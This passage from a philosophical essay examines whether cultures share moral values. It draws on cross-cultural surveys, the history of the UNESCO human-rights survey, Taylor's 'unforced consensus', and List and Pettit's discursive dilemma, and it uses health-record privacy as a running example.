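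Some passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves fit the theory less neatly. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and the !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting and made heroes of their healers. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases one cooperative value has outweighed another, as bravery outweighs property when people admire a daring thief. This explanation works for the cattle raid, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any society that condemned one of the seven values could be said to prefer another.

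Both studies measured shared verdicts. In a comment published with the first study, the psychologist Paul Bloom complained that it never explains why people regard cooperation as *moral* and not just pleasant or useful. Two ethnographers' accounts of the Navajo show how much a count of verdicts can miss. One reports that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid. The other reports that they consider help free and see help in return as a fresh act of goodwill, not a repayment. A Navajo man told him, "Thanks, you can do it again some day." Neighbours would help each other on either account, but their reason would be debt in the first and goodwill in the second.

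### How cultures rank what they value

Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present, not how much it mattered, but they had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently. Some put family above the wider group and others did the reverse, and some insisted on revenge where others cared more about keeping the peace.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. They analysed answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022, and measured how far apart the national averages were in each round. Countries had moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first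 and most recent surveys, the share of people choosing obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

This is compatible with the findings about cooperation. An Australian and a Pakistani parent can both think it good that children respect their elders, and Curry and colleagues would then count respect as a value in both societies. The parents differ over whether respect is one of the most important qualities. The survey covers both priorities of this kind and judgments, such as whether divorce is ever justifiable, and Jackson and Medvedev did not study the reasons behind either.

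Their results also bear on the fear of uniformity. Values diverged worldwide over four decades, despite trade, travel, foreign television and rising wealth. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but the gap between their views on homosexuality widened by half because Canadians' views changed faster. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike in their values. The worldwide divergence was sharpest in the earlier survey rounds and later slowed, and different questions might have produced different results.

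National averages can make cultures look more unified than they are. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) examines whether people put nature or human beings first, using surveys of 7,443 students and 640,178 members of the general public. At least a quarter valued nature more and about 35% valued humans more, but the characteristics of their countries explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in the moral worth they assigned. On this question at least, knowing a person's nationality reveals little about their priorities.

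People can also share two values but disagree about which matters more when they conflict. In a 1992 paper, the psychologists Joan Miller and David Bersoff compared how Americans and Hindu Indians judged conflicts between justice and duties to other people. In one story, a man can deliver the rings to his best friend's wedding only if he steals a train ticket. The Indians were more likely than the Americans to put the duty to the friend first, but a person could make either choice while believing that theft is wrong and that friends matter.

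### Why people make the judgments they do

The anthropologist Richard Shweder studied people's reasons more directly. In part of this work, he and his colleagues asked people in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar to explain their moral judgments. He sorted the explanations into three "ethics", which *Separate and unequal*, a recent paper on moral psychology, summarises as concerns with harm and fairness (autonomy), one's group (community) and purity (divinity).

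Suppose an official reads his neighbour's health records out of curiosity. One critic objects that he has wronged her by ignoring her wishes. Another says he has disgraced his office and shamed her family. A third says the body's secrets are sacred and he has defiled himself by prying into them. All three might condemn him equally harshly, and a survey that measured only how wrong they thought he was would then show perfect agreement.

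Reasons of the third kind, those of divinity, are probably the hardest to share. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports on a questionnaire study in which purity varied with culture more than any other moral concern, and people from less Western and less wealthy societies cared about it more. Purity matters in the West too. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argue that people's worries about pressure on the poor cannot fully explain why they oppose the sale of kidneys. They think the opposition comes from a belief that the human body is sacred. If they are right, many people in secular countries hold reasons of divinity without having a name for them.

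Miller and Bersoff found a subtler difference in 1994, when they asked Americans and Indians about people who help someone to return a favour. The Americans thought that such a person acted less from her own wish to help than someone who owed nothing, but the Indians saw no such difference. Both groups could approve of repaying favours, but only the Americans saw the obligation as competing with the helper's own wishes.

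In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) studied how people judge reasons. They changed the details of a story and checked whether the verdict changed. Their 322 participants came from Los Angeles, the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa and eight small-scale societies, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Each person heard four stories about a blow, a theft, a poisoned well or a broken food taboo. In some versions the culprit acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. People then rated how bad the act was, whether the culprit deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

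Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when the act was intentional. The effect was strongest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but it was not significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Even when someone poisoned a village well, intent made little or no difference to how harshly Hadza, Himba and Yasawan people judged him.

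The same people also heard stories in which a man hits someone but has a possible excuse. In every society, they blamed him less if he was defending himself or had to get past the person to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes largely excused him in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. No society accepted as an excuse his sincere belief that hitting weak people toughens them up. This suggests that people everywhere expect moral beliefs to meet a standard beyond sincerity, although the man in the story was at odds with his own community, not a foreigner following the customs of his home.

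The Himba and the Yasawans may think intentions matter even if their ratings don't show it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They believe that disaster follows even if the couple did not know they were related, that innocent people suffer, and that the whole community must repair the damage. They also understand that a couple who did not know are less to blame. They are considering both who is at fault and what such an act does to society. Someone on Yasawa who rates an accidental poisoning as very bad may similarly be thinking about the village and not the poisoner. If so, he and a Californian may accept the same reasons but apply them to different questions. Barrett and colleagues inferred people's reasons from their ratings, so their main results cannot settle which explanation is right.

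*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), which covers ordinary behaviour in 90 societies, is the study that comes closest to measuring shared reasons. People in different societies largely agreed about whether a given act is vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless, but disagreed about how much each of these concerns matters. More individualistic societies were more permissive overall and more relaxed about vulgarity, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

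For example, a Thai and a Dutch passenger might both notice that a man swearing loudly on a bus is being vulgar and disturbing other people. The Thai passenger might mind the vulgarity more, and the Dutch passenger the disturbance. They would share the same reasons but weigh them differently, which is almost the reverse of the monk and the lawyer's position. This is encouraging for moral dialogue, since each can see what the other objects to. But three broad concerns about everyday manners are much easier to share than a view about whether people have an enduring self.

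### Values too thin to settle disputes

Critics of the second option can use this evidence to argue that the values nearly everyone shares may be too general to settle disputes, and that cultures may not share the more specific values that could settle them.

People on opposite sides of a dispute can both appeal to the list of seven cooperative values. Suppose a ministry wants to sell patients' records and a patient objects. She can appeal to respect for property, since Curry and colleagues included people's homes and personal space under that heading. The minister can appeal to respect for superiors and the good of the group, which are also on the list, and the list does not rank them. The values are also very broad. Reciprocity covers both revenge for an injury and forgiveness of someone who apologises, so one family in a feud could use it to defend retaliation and the other to defend reconciliation.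 And while 90% of the societies valued property, they varied considerably over who could own what, and in some of them people could own other people.

Even people in the same culture who share a value can disagree about what it requires. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another, and both then judged how to divide the earnings. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide them in proportion to the work, while the other thought equal shares fairer. Both at least said they cared about fairness, but each favoured the version that paid them more.

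Sharing thick values does not guarantee agreement either. David Wong points out that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. They disagreed even though their shared tradition gave great weight to both family and righteousness. Wong doubts that any framework can show that every serious conflict of this kind has one correct answer.

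The dilemma is therefore real, but thin values can still rule some options out, even if they cannot settle which of the remaining options is best. If officials used identity cards to find and arrest members of a minority who had done nothing wrong, a Buddhist, a Kantian and a Quechua farmer could all condemn it without first agreeing on a theory of privacy. Governments that do such things often deny the facts or accuse the victims of some crime, and their critics then need evidence more than additional values.

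The second half of the dilemma also assumes that a value must be common to all humanity to be useful in an argument. Most moral arguments are between particular people, who may share much more than what all humans share. Since neighbouring countries have grown more alike, a Thai and a Laotian can probably argue about face in some detail, while a Thai and a Dutch person have less in common to draw on. The drafters of a worldwide treaty still need values that every party accepts, so the first half of the dilemma remains a serious problem for them.

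### Common needs as an explanation of agreement

Defenders of the second option can also say that cultures start with the same needs rather than the same values. Everyone begins life helpless, falls ill and has to rely on people who could harm them. Any tradition that lasts has to deal with this, which is why monks and lawyers both have rules about patients' secrets. Alfano and colleagues compare moral rules to eating utensils, which differ from place to place but do the same job. For example, a monastery may protect patients through a vow and a Dutch hospital through a statute.

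Shared values explain agreement without requiring cultures to become alike. Unlike chance, they also provide a reason to offer the third government, which wanted to sell its citizens' records. The monk and the lawyer can point out that its citizens also fall ill, and that people who fear their records will be exposed may avoid the doctor.

However, what causes people to hold a norm need not be their reason for holding it. Perhaps concern for the sick became widespread because it helped groups to survive, but the monk's reason for opposing the sale of records is not his group's survival. Bloom similarly notes that rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any notion of right and wrong. A common need gives people a common reason only if they treat the need as a reason. They can easily do so in this case, because anyone can notice that sick people need to speak freely to a doctor and can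 mention this in an argument. They are less likely to be able to do the same with purity or honour, even if those also turned out to serve some need.

Human needs also explain norms that many people would not want to justify. Groups need to keep order, which deference to chiefs does, and to deter attacks, which revenge can do. David Wong would ask how well such norms promote cooperation, but people can cooperate smoothly under a hierarchy that treats some of them badly. Anyone who objects on behalf of those at the bottom has to say whose needs count and how much, and cultures disagree about that too.

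Beyond food, health and safety, people may not agree on what human beings need. A Buddhist might name freedom from craving, while a Quechua farmer might name work that helps sustain the cosmos. ProSocial World (2018), in an article on the 60-society study, suggests that knowing about humanity's common moral core could help people of different cultures understand one another. It may well help, since it is easier to listen to a stranger who also looks after her parents and keeps her promises. But although the need to trust one's doctor gives the monk, the lawyer and the third government a reason not to sell health records, it does not settle whether a ministry may keep the records for ten years, or let researchers use them to find a treatment for epilepsy.

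## Agreeing on a norm for different reasons

When common needs don't settle a moral question, people may still agree on the answer, each for reasons that the others reject. Under the third option in the trilemma, such agreement is due to chance. Philosophers have debated this mostly in connection with human rights, because in 1948 the United Nations adopted a single list of rights for people of every religion and ideology, and people have disagreed ever since about what justifies it.

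### Maritain and the question "why"

Jacques Maritain (1882–1973) was a French Catholic philosopher who believed in natural law, moral principles that belong to human nature and that reason can discover. The historian Samuel Moyn recounts in *On the champions of human rights* that in 1942, while Maritain was in exile, leaflets with his argument for human rights fell on occupied France.

In November 1947, Maritain told a UNESCO conference in Mexico City that people as divided as its members could not share a theory of the world or of human beings, but could share convictions about what to do. He was certain that only his own justification of human rights rested on truth, but he still agreed about the rights with people who were just as certain of an opposed justification. He thought it mattered a great deal which of them was right, but that no one could demand that the others accept his justification.

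A story in Maritain's book *Man and the State* (1951) made the idea famous. As Angelus News' *How a Catholic Thinker Made Human Rights Universal* retells it, someone at a meeting was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights. The supporters replied that they agreed "provided we are not asked why". Angelus News places the exchange in a drafting session for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Maritain placed it at a meeting of UNESCO's French national commission, which had no part in writing the Declaration.

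His optimism depended on the assumption that the nations concerned would accept the United Nations' democratic charter. A Christian and a rationalist who both believe in democracy already have a good deal in common. He could also explain their agreement by natural law, which many of his opponents could not do. If the principles of natural law are part of human nature, people will tend to recognise them even when they have the wrong theory about them, and delegates who agree on a list of rights are only doing what comes naturally, as Angelus News reports one admirer arguing. A communist would hardly accept this explanation, which relies on one of the justifications in dispute.

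### What UNESCO's survey found

Earlier in 1947, the biologist Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general, and Jacques Havet, a young philosopher on its staff, decided to ask thinkers around the world what principles a declaration of rights could rest on. The anthropologist Mark Goodale reconstructed the episode from archives and describes it in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In March and April, UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 surveys, each with a short history of national declarations and a list of particular rights to consider. Gandhi, the novelist Aldous Huxley and the composer Arnold Schoenberg replied. In June a committee of eight met in Paris under the British historian E. H. Carr to assess the replies. In August it sent its conclusions to the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Declaration with Eleanor Roosevelt in the chair.

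Half a century later, some scholars thought this survey had settled whether human rights were universal. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale recalls telling a political theorist at a Berlin conference in 2005 that anthropologists' evidence counted against universal human rights. The theorist replied that the "UNESCO Philosophers' Committee" had proved the opposite by finding the principles behind human rights in all the world's cultures. Goodale traced this claim to a 2001 book about Roosevelt by the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon. Her main source was a selection of the replies, published by UNESCO in 1949 with an introduction by Maritain. The survey had become useful in the 1990s, when Asian politicians and postcolonial critics were attacking human rights as Western. Goodale's article *The Myth of Universality* (2018) treats the survey's rediscovery as a sign of how much people want the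 story of universal agreement to be true.

*The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* still repeats a version of the legend when it says that Maritain assembled a Philosophers' Committee in 1946 as part of the preparations for the Declaration, and that the committee's work then moved to the Commission. The survey began only in 1947, Maritain was not among the eight members Goodale lists, and Moyn says that he was not directly involved in making the Declaration.

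The archives show a smaller project with more disagreement. Goodale counts about 60 replies. In a letter to Roosevelt, *Communication Addressed by the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, Havet (1947) put the number at about 70, out of some 150 philosophers and UNESCO's national commissions who were asked. On either count, most did not answer. UNESCO's 1949 volume contained 30 replies. Goodale found 22 more, and letters from people explaining why they refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. Many on the left regarded the rights of man as a relic of the eighteenth century. The British critic Herbert Read did reply, but he doubted that rights existed on a universal scale at all.

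UNESCO also failed to shape the Declaration. When the Commission discussed the UNESCO report in a closed meeting in Geneva in December 1947, most members apparently had no idea that UNESCO had been conducting a survey, and some were angry. The Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to send the report to member states or use it in the drafting. But according to Havet's letter from the same month, UNESCO had told the Commission of its plans at the Commission's first session and had stayed in continuous contact with the UN's human rights staff. Both accounts may be accurate, since the staff could have corresponded with UNESCO without the delegates knowing.

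Goodale considers it implausible that the survey demonstrated the universality of human rights, and the way UNESCO conducted it supports his view. The respondents were eminent individuals, and nobody had chosen them to speak for a culture. UNESCO also gave them a list of rights to comment on, so those who approved of the same right had not each arrived at it independently. Two members of the committee that assessed the replies, the British political theorist Harold Laski and the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu, had written replies themselves.

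None of this refutes Maritain's own claim, which was more modest. He held that people who disagree about the grounds of human rights *can* agree on a list of them, and a few examples are enough to show that. Showing that people in every culture do agree would take far more evidence.

### Taylor's three levels

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor revived Maritain's idea at a workshop in Bangkok in March 1996. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, Taylor (1996) asked for less agreement than Rawls's overlapping consensus requires. The parties need to share only norms, without the political argument that Rawls's citizens share.

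Taylor first looks at attempts to name a value that all cultures share. The American political scientist Jack Donnelly had proposed human dignity. The Japanese legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma objected that "dignity" was itself a favourite word of Western philosophers, and proposed the pursuit of spiritual and material well-being. Taylor suspects that Donnelly's term is too tied to one culture and Onuma's too vague. He thinks this does not matter, because a consensus requires agreement only on how people may treat one another. He then separates three things that Westerners tend to run together when they talk about rights:

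- A norm of conduct is a rule about what people may do, such as that officials must not pass on a patient's records.
- A legal form is the way in which a society writes such a rule into law. In the West it is often an individual right, which the patient holds against the officials.
- An underlying justification is a view of human beings and society that makes the rule seem right. The Western one gives great weight to the individual and to her consent.

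A law that merely forbids officials to pass on a patient's records applies to everyone alike. Giving the patient a right makes the protection hers, almost as her property is, so she has a part in enforcing it and can usually waive it. Taylor mentions that because rights can usually be waived, the English philosopher John Locke had to call some of them "inalienable". In the seventeenth century, European thinkers made rights the foundation of politics. They had inherited the idea of a law of nature that came from God, and they recast it as rights that individuals held before any society existed.

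Critics often attack Western legal forms and the philosophy behind them together. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, complained that Western legal culture breaks up communities, and he seemed to Taylor to be attacking Western philosophy along with American courts. If the two can be separated, one can ask which he objected to. Singaporeans might adopt enforceable rights but justify them in Confucian terms, or accept more of the Western view of the individual but protect individuals by other legal means. Taylor suspects that neither simple solution will work and that people will have to modify both the legal forms and the philosophy.

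Buddhist writers on human rights give some support to the separation. Schmidt-Leukel compares two of them, Perera and Junger, who agree that Buddhists can accept the content of human rights. They disagree about the idea of a human right. Junger does not expect that idea to help anyone follow the Buddha's teaching. *A Concept of Rights in Buddhism* (Promta, 2002) reports that many scholars see Buddhist morality as concerned with how a person acts rather than with what she can demand from others, which may explain such doubts. On that view, a monk can accept every prohibition in the Universal Declaration without thinking that anyone has a right.

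The levels are harder to separate when someone wants to waive her protection. Suppose a patient offers to sell her own records to an insurer. If she has a right to keep them private, she can give it up, and the lawyer has no objection. The monk opposes the trade in records because it feeds greed, both the insurer's and hers, and her consent doesn't change that. Their apparent agreement on the norm is therefore incomplete, because they differ over its legal form, which determines who may set the norm aside, and that is part of what the norm permits. Taylor's proposal can handle this case if the parties say explicitly whether consent makes a difference, though they may then find that they agree on less than they thought.

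Agreement may also fail to be "unforced" where people lack political freedom. The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), a report on the workshop, records an objection from the political scientist Donald Emmerson that Taylor was taking the freedoms of a liberal democracy for granted. People under an authoritarian government have little freedom to work out what their traditions imply about rights, and what looks like a society's agreement may be only its government's. Other participants wanted open discussion to begin at the grassroots and warned against excluding any social group from it.

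### One norm with several interpretations

In Taylor's account, the parties accept the same norm for different reasons. Charles Ess, an American philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology, allows them to differ about what the norm requires as well. Ess (2007), in *Cybernetic Pluralism in an Emerging Global Information and Computing Ethics*, bases this on Aristotle's account of words whose several meanings all relate to one thing, which philosophers call *pros hen* ("towards one"). A healthy diet produces health, while healthy kidney function is a sign of it. The two meanings of "healthy" are different but connected, unlike those of "bat" in zoology and baseball. Ess thinks that people in different cultures can likewise interpret one ethical norm in different but connected ways. To do this well, they need what Aristotle called *phronesis*, the practical judgment that fits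 general principles to particular situations.

Ess's main example is the care of old people with kidney disease. In the United States, he writes, a patient with good insurance could expect dialysis at any age, while Britain's health service stopped paying for it at 65. In one community in the Canadian Arctic, old people who could no longer contribute might choose to end their lives. Ess suggests that all three societies were applying the same norm, the health and well-being of the community, with very different resources, though a relativist might conclude that they have no norm in common.

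The example shows that different practices can express the same norm, which relativists often overlook. But Ess names the shared norm after the fact, and it is so broad that almost any practice would fit it. An official could defend refusing dialysis to the poor by saying that it saves the community money. The American practice is also an odd example of concern for the community, since by Ess's own description it protects those who can afford good insurance. To show that the three societies share a norm, Ess would have to say what would violate it.

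Ess would probably answer that good judgment sets the limits. He compares it to the skill of Plato's steersman, who knows what his craft can do and corrects his course when he goes wrong. He also cites the political theorist Joseph Chan, who says Confucians would respect two contradictory decisions if both people had deliberated carefully and with *ren*, or humaneness. This makes sense when each person is deciding how to care for her own parents. It is less helpful when a Thai and a Dutch agency must jointly decide whether a hospital may send its files abroad, because they need one decision.

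### Pak-Hang Wong's objections

Pak-Hang Wong rejects two ways of combining shared norms with cultural difference. He finds the first, which he calls "shared norms, different interpretations", in Ess, although he allows that Ess can be read in other ways. Hongladarom takes the second, "shared norms, different justifications", when he gives a Buddhist defence of privacy, and Maritain and Taylor take it too. Wong judges both by whether a shared norm would entitle people to condemn someone who breaks it, wherever she lives.

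He argues that different interpretations fail this requirement because Ess never settles what makes an interpretation legitimate. Ess asks only that interpretations have a common point of reference, and if any fact can serve as one, people can justify contradictory policies under the same norm. A government that reads its citizens' letters could claim to be interpreting privacy in its own way. This is a fair complaint about Ess's theory as it stands. It shows that the theory needs a limit on interpretation, but not that such a limit is impossible. Courts within one country, for example, interpret the same law differently and still rule some readings out.

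His case against different justifications is more surprising. Wong is not troubled, as many critics are, that some cultures lack a concept of privacy, because their members may still hold values that support it. His own worry is that cultures contain too many justifications. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Every large culture contains several moral traditions, which disagree with one another.
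2. So its members can usually justify a norm from one part of their culture and its denial from another.
3. Nobody occupies a position from which to decide which of these justifications is more legitimate.
4. So the culture supports the norm and its denial equally, and it is possible that no norm can ever be shared.

At worst, Wong adds, the approach is logically inconsistent.

The Thai case seems to support the second step. Carnegie Council's *Authoritarian Culture and the Struggle for Human Rights in Thailand* (1995) describes some old laws that restrained a king's unjust use of power and others that upheld his godlike status and let him do as he pleased. Reformers and royalists can therefore both cite Thai tradition accurately.

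However, the conclusion does not follow, because people, rather than cultures, accept norms. The reformer accepts limits on royal power and the royalist rejects them, and neither holds contradictory views. If the royalist and a Dutch monarchist changed their minds, they would share a norm with the reformer, even though the old laws would still contain grounds for rejecting it. Agreement requires that people accept a norm after weighing the considerations they know of, but not that it be impossible to construct a case against it.

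The third step is doubtful too. Even if there is no neutral judge, the two justifications may not be equally good. Thais can ask, without leaving their tradition, which one relies on a false claim about the king, or which fits better with other things that both sides believe. If the lack of a judge made all justifications equal, the same argument would show that the Dutch share no norms, because utilitarians and Kantians in Amsterdam also disagree about what justifies them.

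It would also count against the shared values that Wong proposes instead. He wants to find basic values that hold across cultures and that everyone has a responsibility to promote, and he mentions human flourishing and people's capabilities as candidates. He favors this approach partly because it would draw attention to matters that debates about rules neglect, such as unequal access to technology. But he also observes that people in one culture can interpret the same value differently. If this complexity undermines shared norms, it should also undermine flourishing, which a Confucian, a Daoist and an economist might each describe differently. Wong could reply that he would define the shared values normatively, as values people *ought* to hold, but a defender of shared norms can do the same.

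Part of his worry is still justified. If a tradition is rich enough to support almost anything, a scholar who starts with the privacy norm and searches Buddhist texts for support will probably find some. Her success shows that Buddhists can accept the norm without giving up their religion, but it gives little reason to think the norm is right, because she might have found support for the opposite norm just as easily.

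### Coincidence and explained agreement

Habermas complained that Rawls relied on luck. An agreement may look lucky because the parties reached it independently, or because nothing about the merits of the norm led either of them to it. When two doctors make the same diagnosis, the second opinion is worth having because they examined the patient separately, whereas two fortune-tellers who name the same disease agree only by coincidence.

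Suppose, for example, that thinkers in each of two traditions accept 80% of sound norms and 40% of unsound ones, and that a particular norm has a 50% chance of being sound. If thinkers in one tradition accept it, the probability that it is sound rises to 67%. If thinkers in the other tradition accept it independently, the probability rises to 80%, but if the second group only copied the first, it stays at 67%. If thinkers in both traditions can find support for any norm, as Wong's argument suggests, their agreement leaves the probability at 50%. Nobody knows the true percentages, but the comparison does not depend on these particular ones.

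The lawyer can therefore learn something from the monk's agreement even though she rejects the doctrine of no-self. Sailors who believed the sun went round the earth still steered well by it. Buddhists may likewise have learned over centuries how people misuse secrets, and explained it with a theory she thinks is false. This depends on whether they would have noticed if the norm did harm. Habermas could object that a norm, unlike a diagnosis, becomes valid partly through joint examination, so independent agreement would show at most that such an examination was likely to succeed.

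Few of the well-known cases are coincidences in the fortune-tellers' sense. Some result from borrowing. Ess cites research suggesting that young people in Japan, Thailand and China increasingly insist on Western-style individual privacy, partly because of exposure to Western ideas and partly because they can now afford it. Their agreement with young Europeans is not independent, so it is weaker evidence for the value of privacy than two separate discoveries would be, though it may still be some evidence. A Thai student who has lived in a crowded family house and then in her own room can compare the two, which most Europeans her age cannot. But if she is only following a fashion, her preference adds nothing to the case for privacy.

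Other agreements result from economic pressure. European Union law restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without equivalent protection, and governments that wanted European trade passed similar laws. The legal scholar Dan Burk called the spread of these rules "viral". Ess also reports that China accepted protections for medical research subjects, which were foreign to its earlier medical practice, because it could not join the World Trade Organization in 2001 without them. Such agreements can protect patients well, and other governments can rely on them for as long as the trade is worth having. But they are not evidence that the rules are right, because a government that accepts a rule to gain access to a market would presumably have accepted a worse one on the same terms.

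The Universal Declaration was negotiated, which makes it harder to assess. Eleanor Roosevelt recalls in *The Promise of Human Rights* that when the drafting committee met in June 1947, the Soviet and Byelorussian delegates had few instructions from home and no authority to vote on an unfinished text. They represented governments and could not simply follow the better argument. The Canadian diplomat John Humphrey, who compiled the first drafts, remembered debates dominated by "Catholics and communists, with the latter a poor second", according to Angelus News. Yet the Declaration does not read like a victory for either side. De Baets (2026) describes it as marked by natural law but not determined by it.

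A clause that survives attempts by both Catholics and communists to remove it has been tested more severely than one written by people who trust each other. But delegates also trade clauses and choose vague words so that each side can claim success, and neither practice is evidence for the norm. The strength of the evidence also depends on who takes part. In 1948 large parts of Asia and Africa were still under colonial rule, so many of the people whom the Declaration describes as equal had no delegate to object on their behalf. The agreement of those who were present is therefore some evidence for the rights on the list, and stronger evidence for those that the parties had strong motives to oppose.

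So "chance" is usually the wrong word for agreement without common grounds. The complaint behind it was that such agreement gives the parties nothing to say to someone who thinks differently, like the third government that wants to sell its citizens' health records. Whether that is so depends on how the agreement came about. If the monk's country and the lawyer's adopted the same rule only to keep European trade, they can warn the third government that it will lose customers. If instead two traditions with little contact each came to protect the privacy of the sick, the two countries can point out that people who agree about almost nothing else have repeatedly found this rule worth keeping. This gives the third government's ministers a reason to suspect that they have overlooked something and to ask what it is, although it doesn't explain what is wrong with selling the records.

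## When agreements for different reasons break down

Suppose the third government stops selling health records and signs a treaty with the monk's country and the lawyer's. The treaty forbids passing on a person's health records without her consent. The delegates had different reasons for signing and left those reasons out of the text. Such a treaty can fail even if everyone who signed it was sincere.

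### New cases

When people agree on a norm, they have certain cases in mind, but their reasons for it also have implications for cases nobody has thought of. For example, the lawyer defends privacy out of respect for autonomy, while the monk defends it as a guard against greed. They may agree about every case they have discussed but disagree about the next one.

The lawyer and the monk already disagree about a patient who wants to sell her own records, since her consent satisfies the lawyer but not the monk. A patient with epilepsy might instead refuse to let a university study her records, even though the researchers have no commercial interest and their work might relieve thousands of people. For the lawyer, her refusal settles the matter. The monk finds no greed in the researchers and much compassion in their purpose, so his reason gives him little ground to object if they study the records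 anyway. Hongladarom gives donors a right to withdraw their genetic material, but this does not settle the matter, because on his theory the right protects donors from people whose motives they cannot see, and another safeguard might protect them equally well.

They also disagree about a benevolent state. A health ministry might secretly read the heartbeat of everyone who wears a smart watch, send an ambulance when a heart fails, and go twenty years without any official misusing the data. The lawyer would still think that the ministry should have asked. The monk may object only because he doubts that anyone can be sure of the officials' motives. If so, better evidence of their good conduct would increase the disagreement, because it would weaken his objection but not the lawyer's.

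The lawyer's reasoning is harder to apply to the dead. A publisher wants to buy the medical file of an actress who died fifty years ago, left no family and had asked for secrecy. A historian wants to read the same file to learn how doctors treated women. If the right to privacy ends when a person can no longer make decisions, the lawyer must allow both requests. If the actress's wishes still bind others, as a will does, she must refuse both. The monk would probably refuse the publisher and allow the historian, so he would disagree with the lawyer about one request either way.

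| Case | Respect for autonomy | Guard against greed |
|---|---|---|
| A patient sells her records to an insurer | Permitted | Wrong |
| Researchers use the records of a patient who refused | Wrong | Probably permitted |
| A trustworthy ministry secretly monitors heartbeats | Wrong | Probably permitted |
| A publisher buys the dead actress's file | Permitted if the right ends at death | Wrong |
| A historian reads the file against her wishes | Wrong if her wishes still bind | Probably permitted |

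None of this shows that the original agreement was unreal, since Kantians also disagree with one another about the dead, and judges who agree on the purpose of a law often apply it differently. But two Kantians can argue about what respect for autonomy requires after death, while the lawyer and the monk have no such common question. Their agreement can survive a few unexpected cases, but if new technology keeps producing them, they will need another way to decide.

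### A norm that all accept for reasons that most reject

The signatories might prepare for new cases by adding a preamble that explains why the norm is right. A Kantian, a Buddhist and a Confucian delegate list three possible reasons: sharing a patient's records violates her autonomy, encourages greed, or shames her family. They agree that any one of these would justify the norm and that nothing else would. Each delegate accepts one reason and rejects the other two.

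| Delegate | Autonomy | Greed | Family shame | The norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Buddhist | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confucian | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The delegates accept the norm unanimously if they vote on it. But if they vote on the reasons, each reason loses two to one, and they ought to conclude that nothing justifies the norm.

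The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this kind of conflict in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Pettit named it the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if he had a valid contract and broke it. One judge thinks both conditions hold, another accepts only the contract, and a third accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each condition, but only the first judge finds him liable. The delegates have the reverse problem, since they all accept the conclusion but a majority rejects each ground for it.

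List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can let members hold whatever consistent judgments they like, give every member equal weight, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. The delegates therefore have to give up at least one of these requirements. They could vote only on the norm and leave the preamble blank, or vote only on the reasons and lose a norm that they all want. They could also adopt any reason that a third of them support, which saves the norm but fills the preamble with reasons that most of them think unsound.

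Most negotiators would leave the preamble blank, and they would lose little if all they needed was a rule. But a court that later had to apply the treaty to the dead actress would have difficulty, because judges usually extend a rule by asking what it is for, and no answer to that question has majority support.

The votes may even cast doubt on the norm itself, although every delegate accepts it. Suppose the norm starts with a 50% chance of being justified, the three reasons are independent and equally likely to be sound, and each delegate judges each reason correctly two times in three. After the vote, each reason has one supporter and two opponents, and the chance that at least one of them is sound falls to about 31%.

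Independent agreement can still be evidence for a norm if the delegates judge norms better than they judge the reasons for them. This is plausible for norms about patients' ordinary secrets, because every tradition has long experience with such secrets. Nobody has comparable experience of a state that monitors every heartbeat, so the delegates must rely almost entirely on their theories in that case.

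### Agreement that rests on opposite expectations

People sometimes support the same policy because they disagree about what it will do. Mongin (2015) uses such cases in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* to argue against the Pareto principle, a common assumption in economics that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. He imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their country's old way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening the old ways. Mongin thinks that an international organisation should not treat their unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge.

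In a numerical example, a patients' group and a security ministry both support a national database of health records. The police never gain access to it in outcome X, but they do in outcome Y. Having no database has a value of zero.

| | Probability of X | Value of X | Value of Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' group | 0.9 | 10 | −20 | (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −20) = 7 |
| Ministry | 0.1 | −20 | 10 | (0.1 × −20) + (0.9 × 10) = 7 |
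| Average of the two | 0.5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

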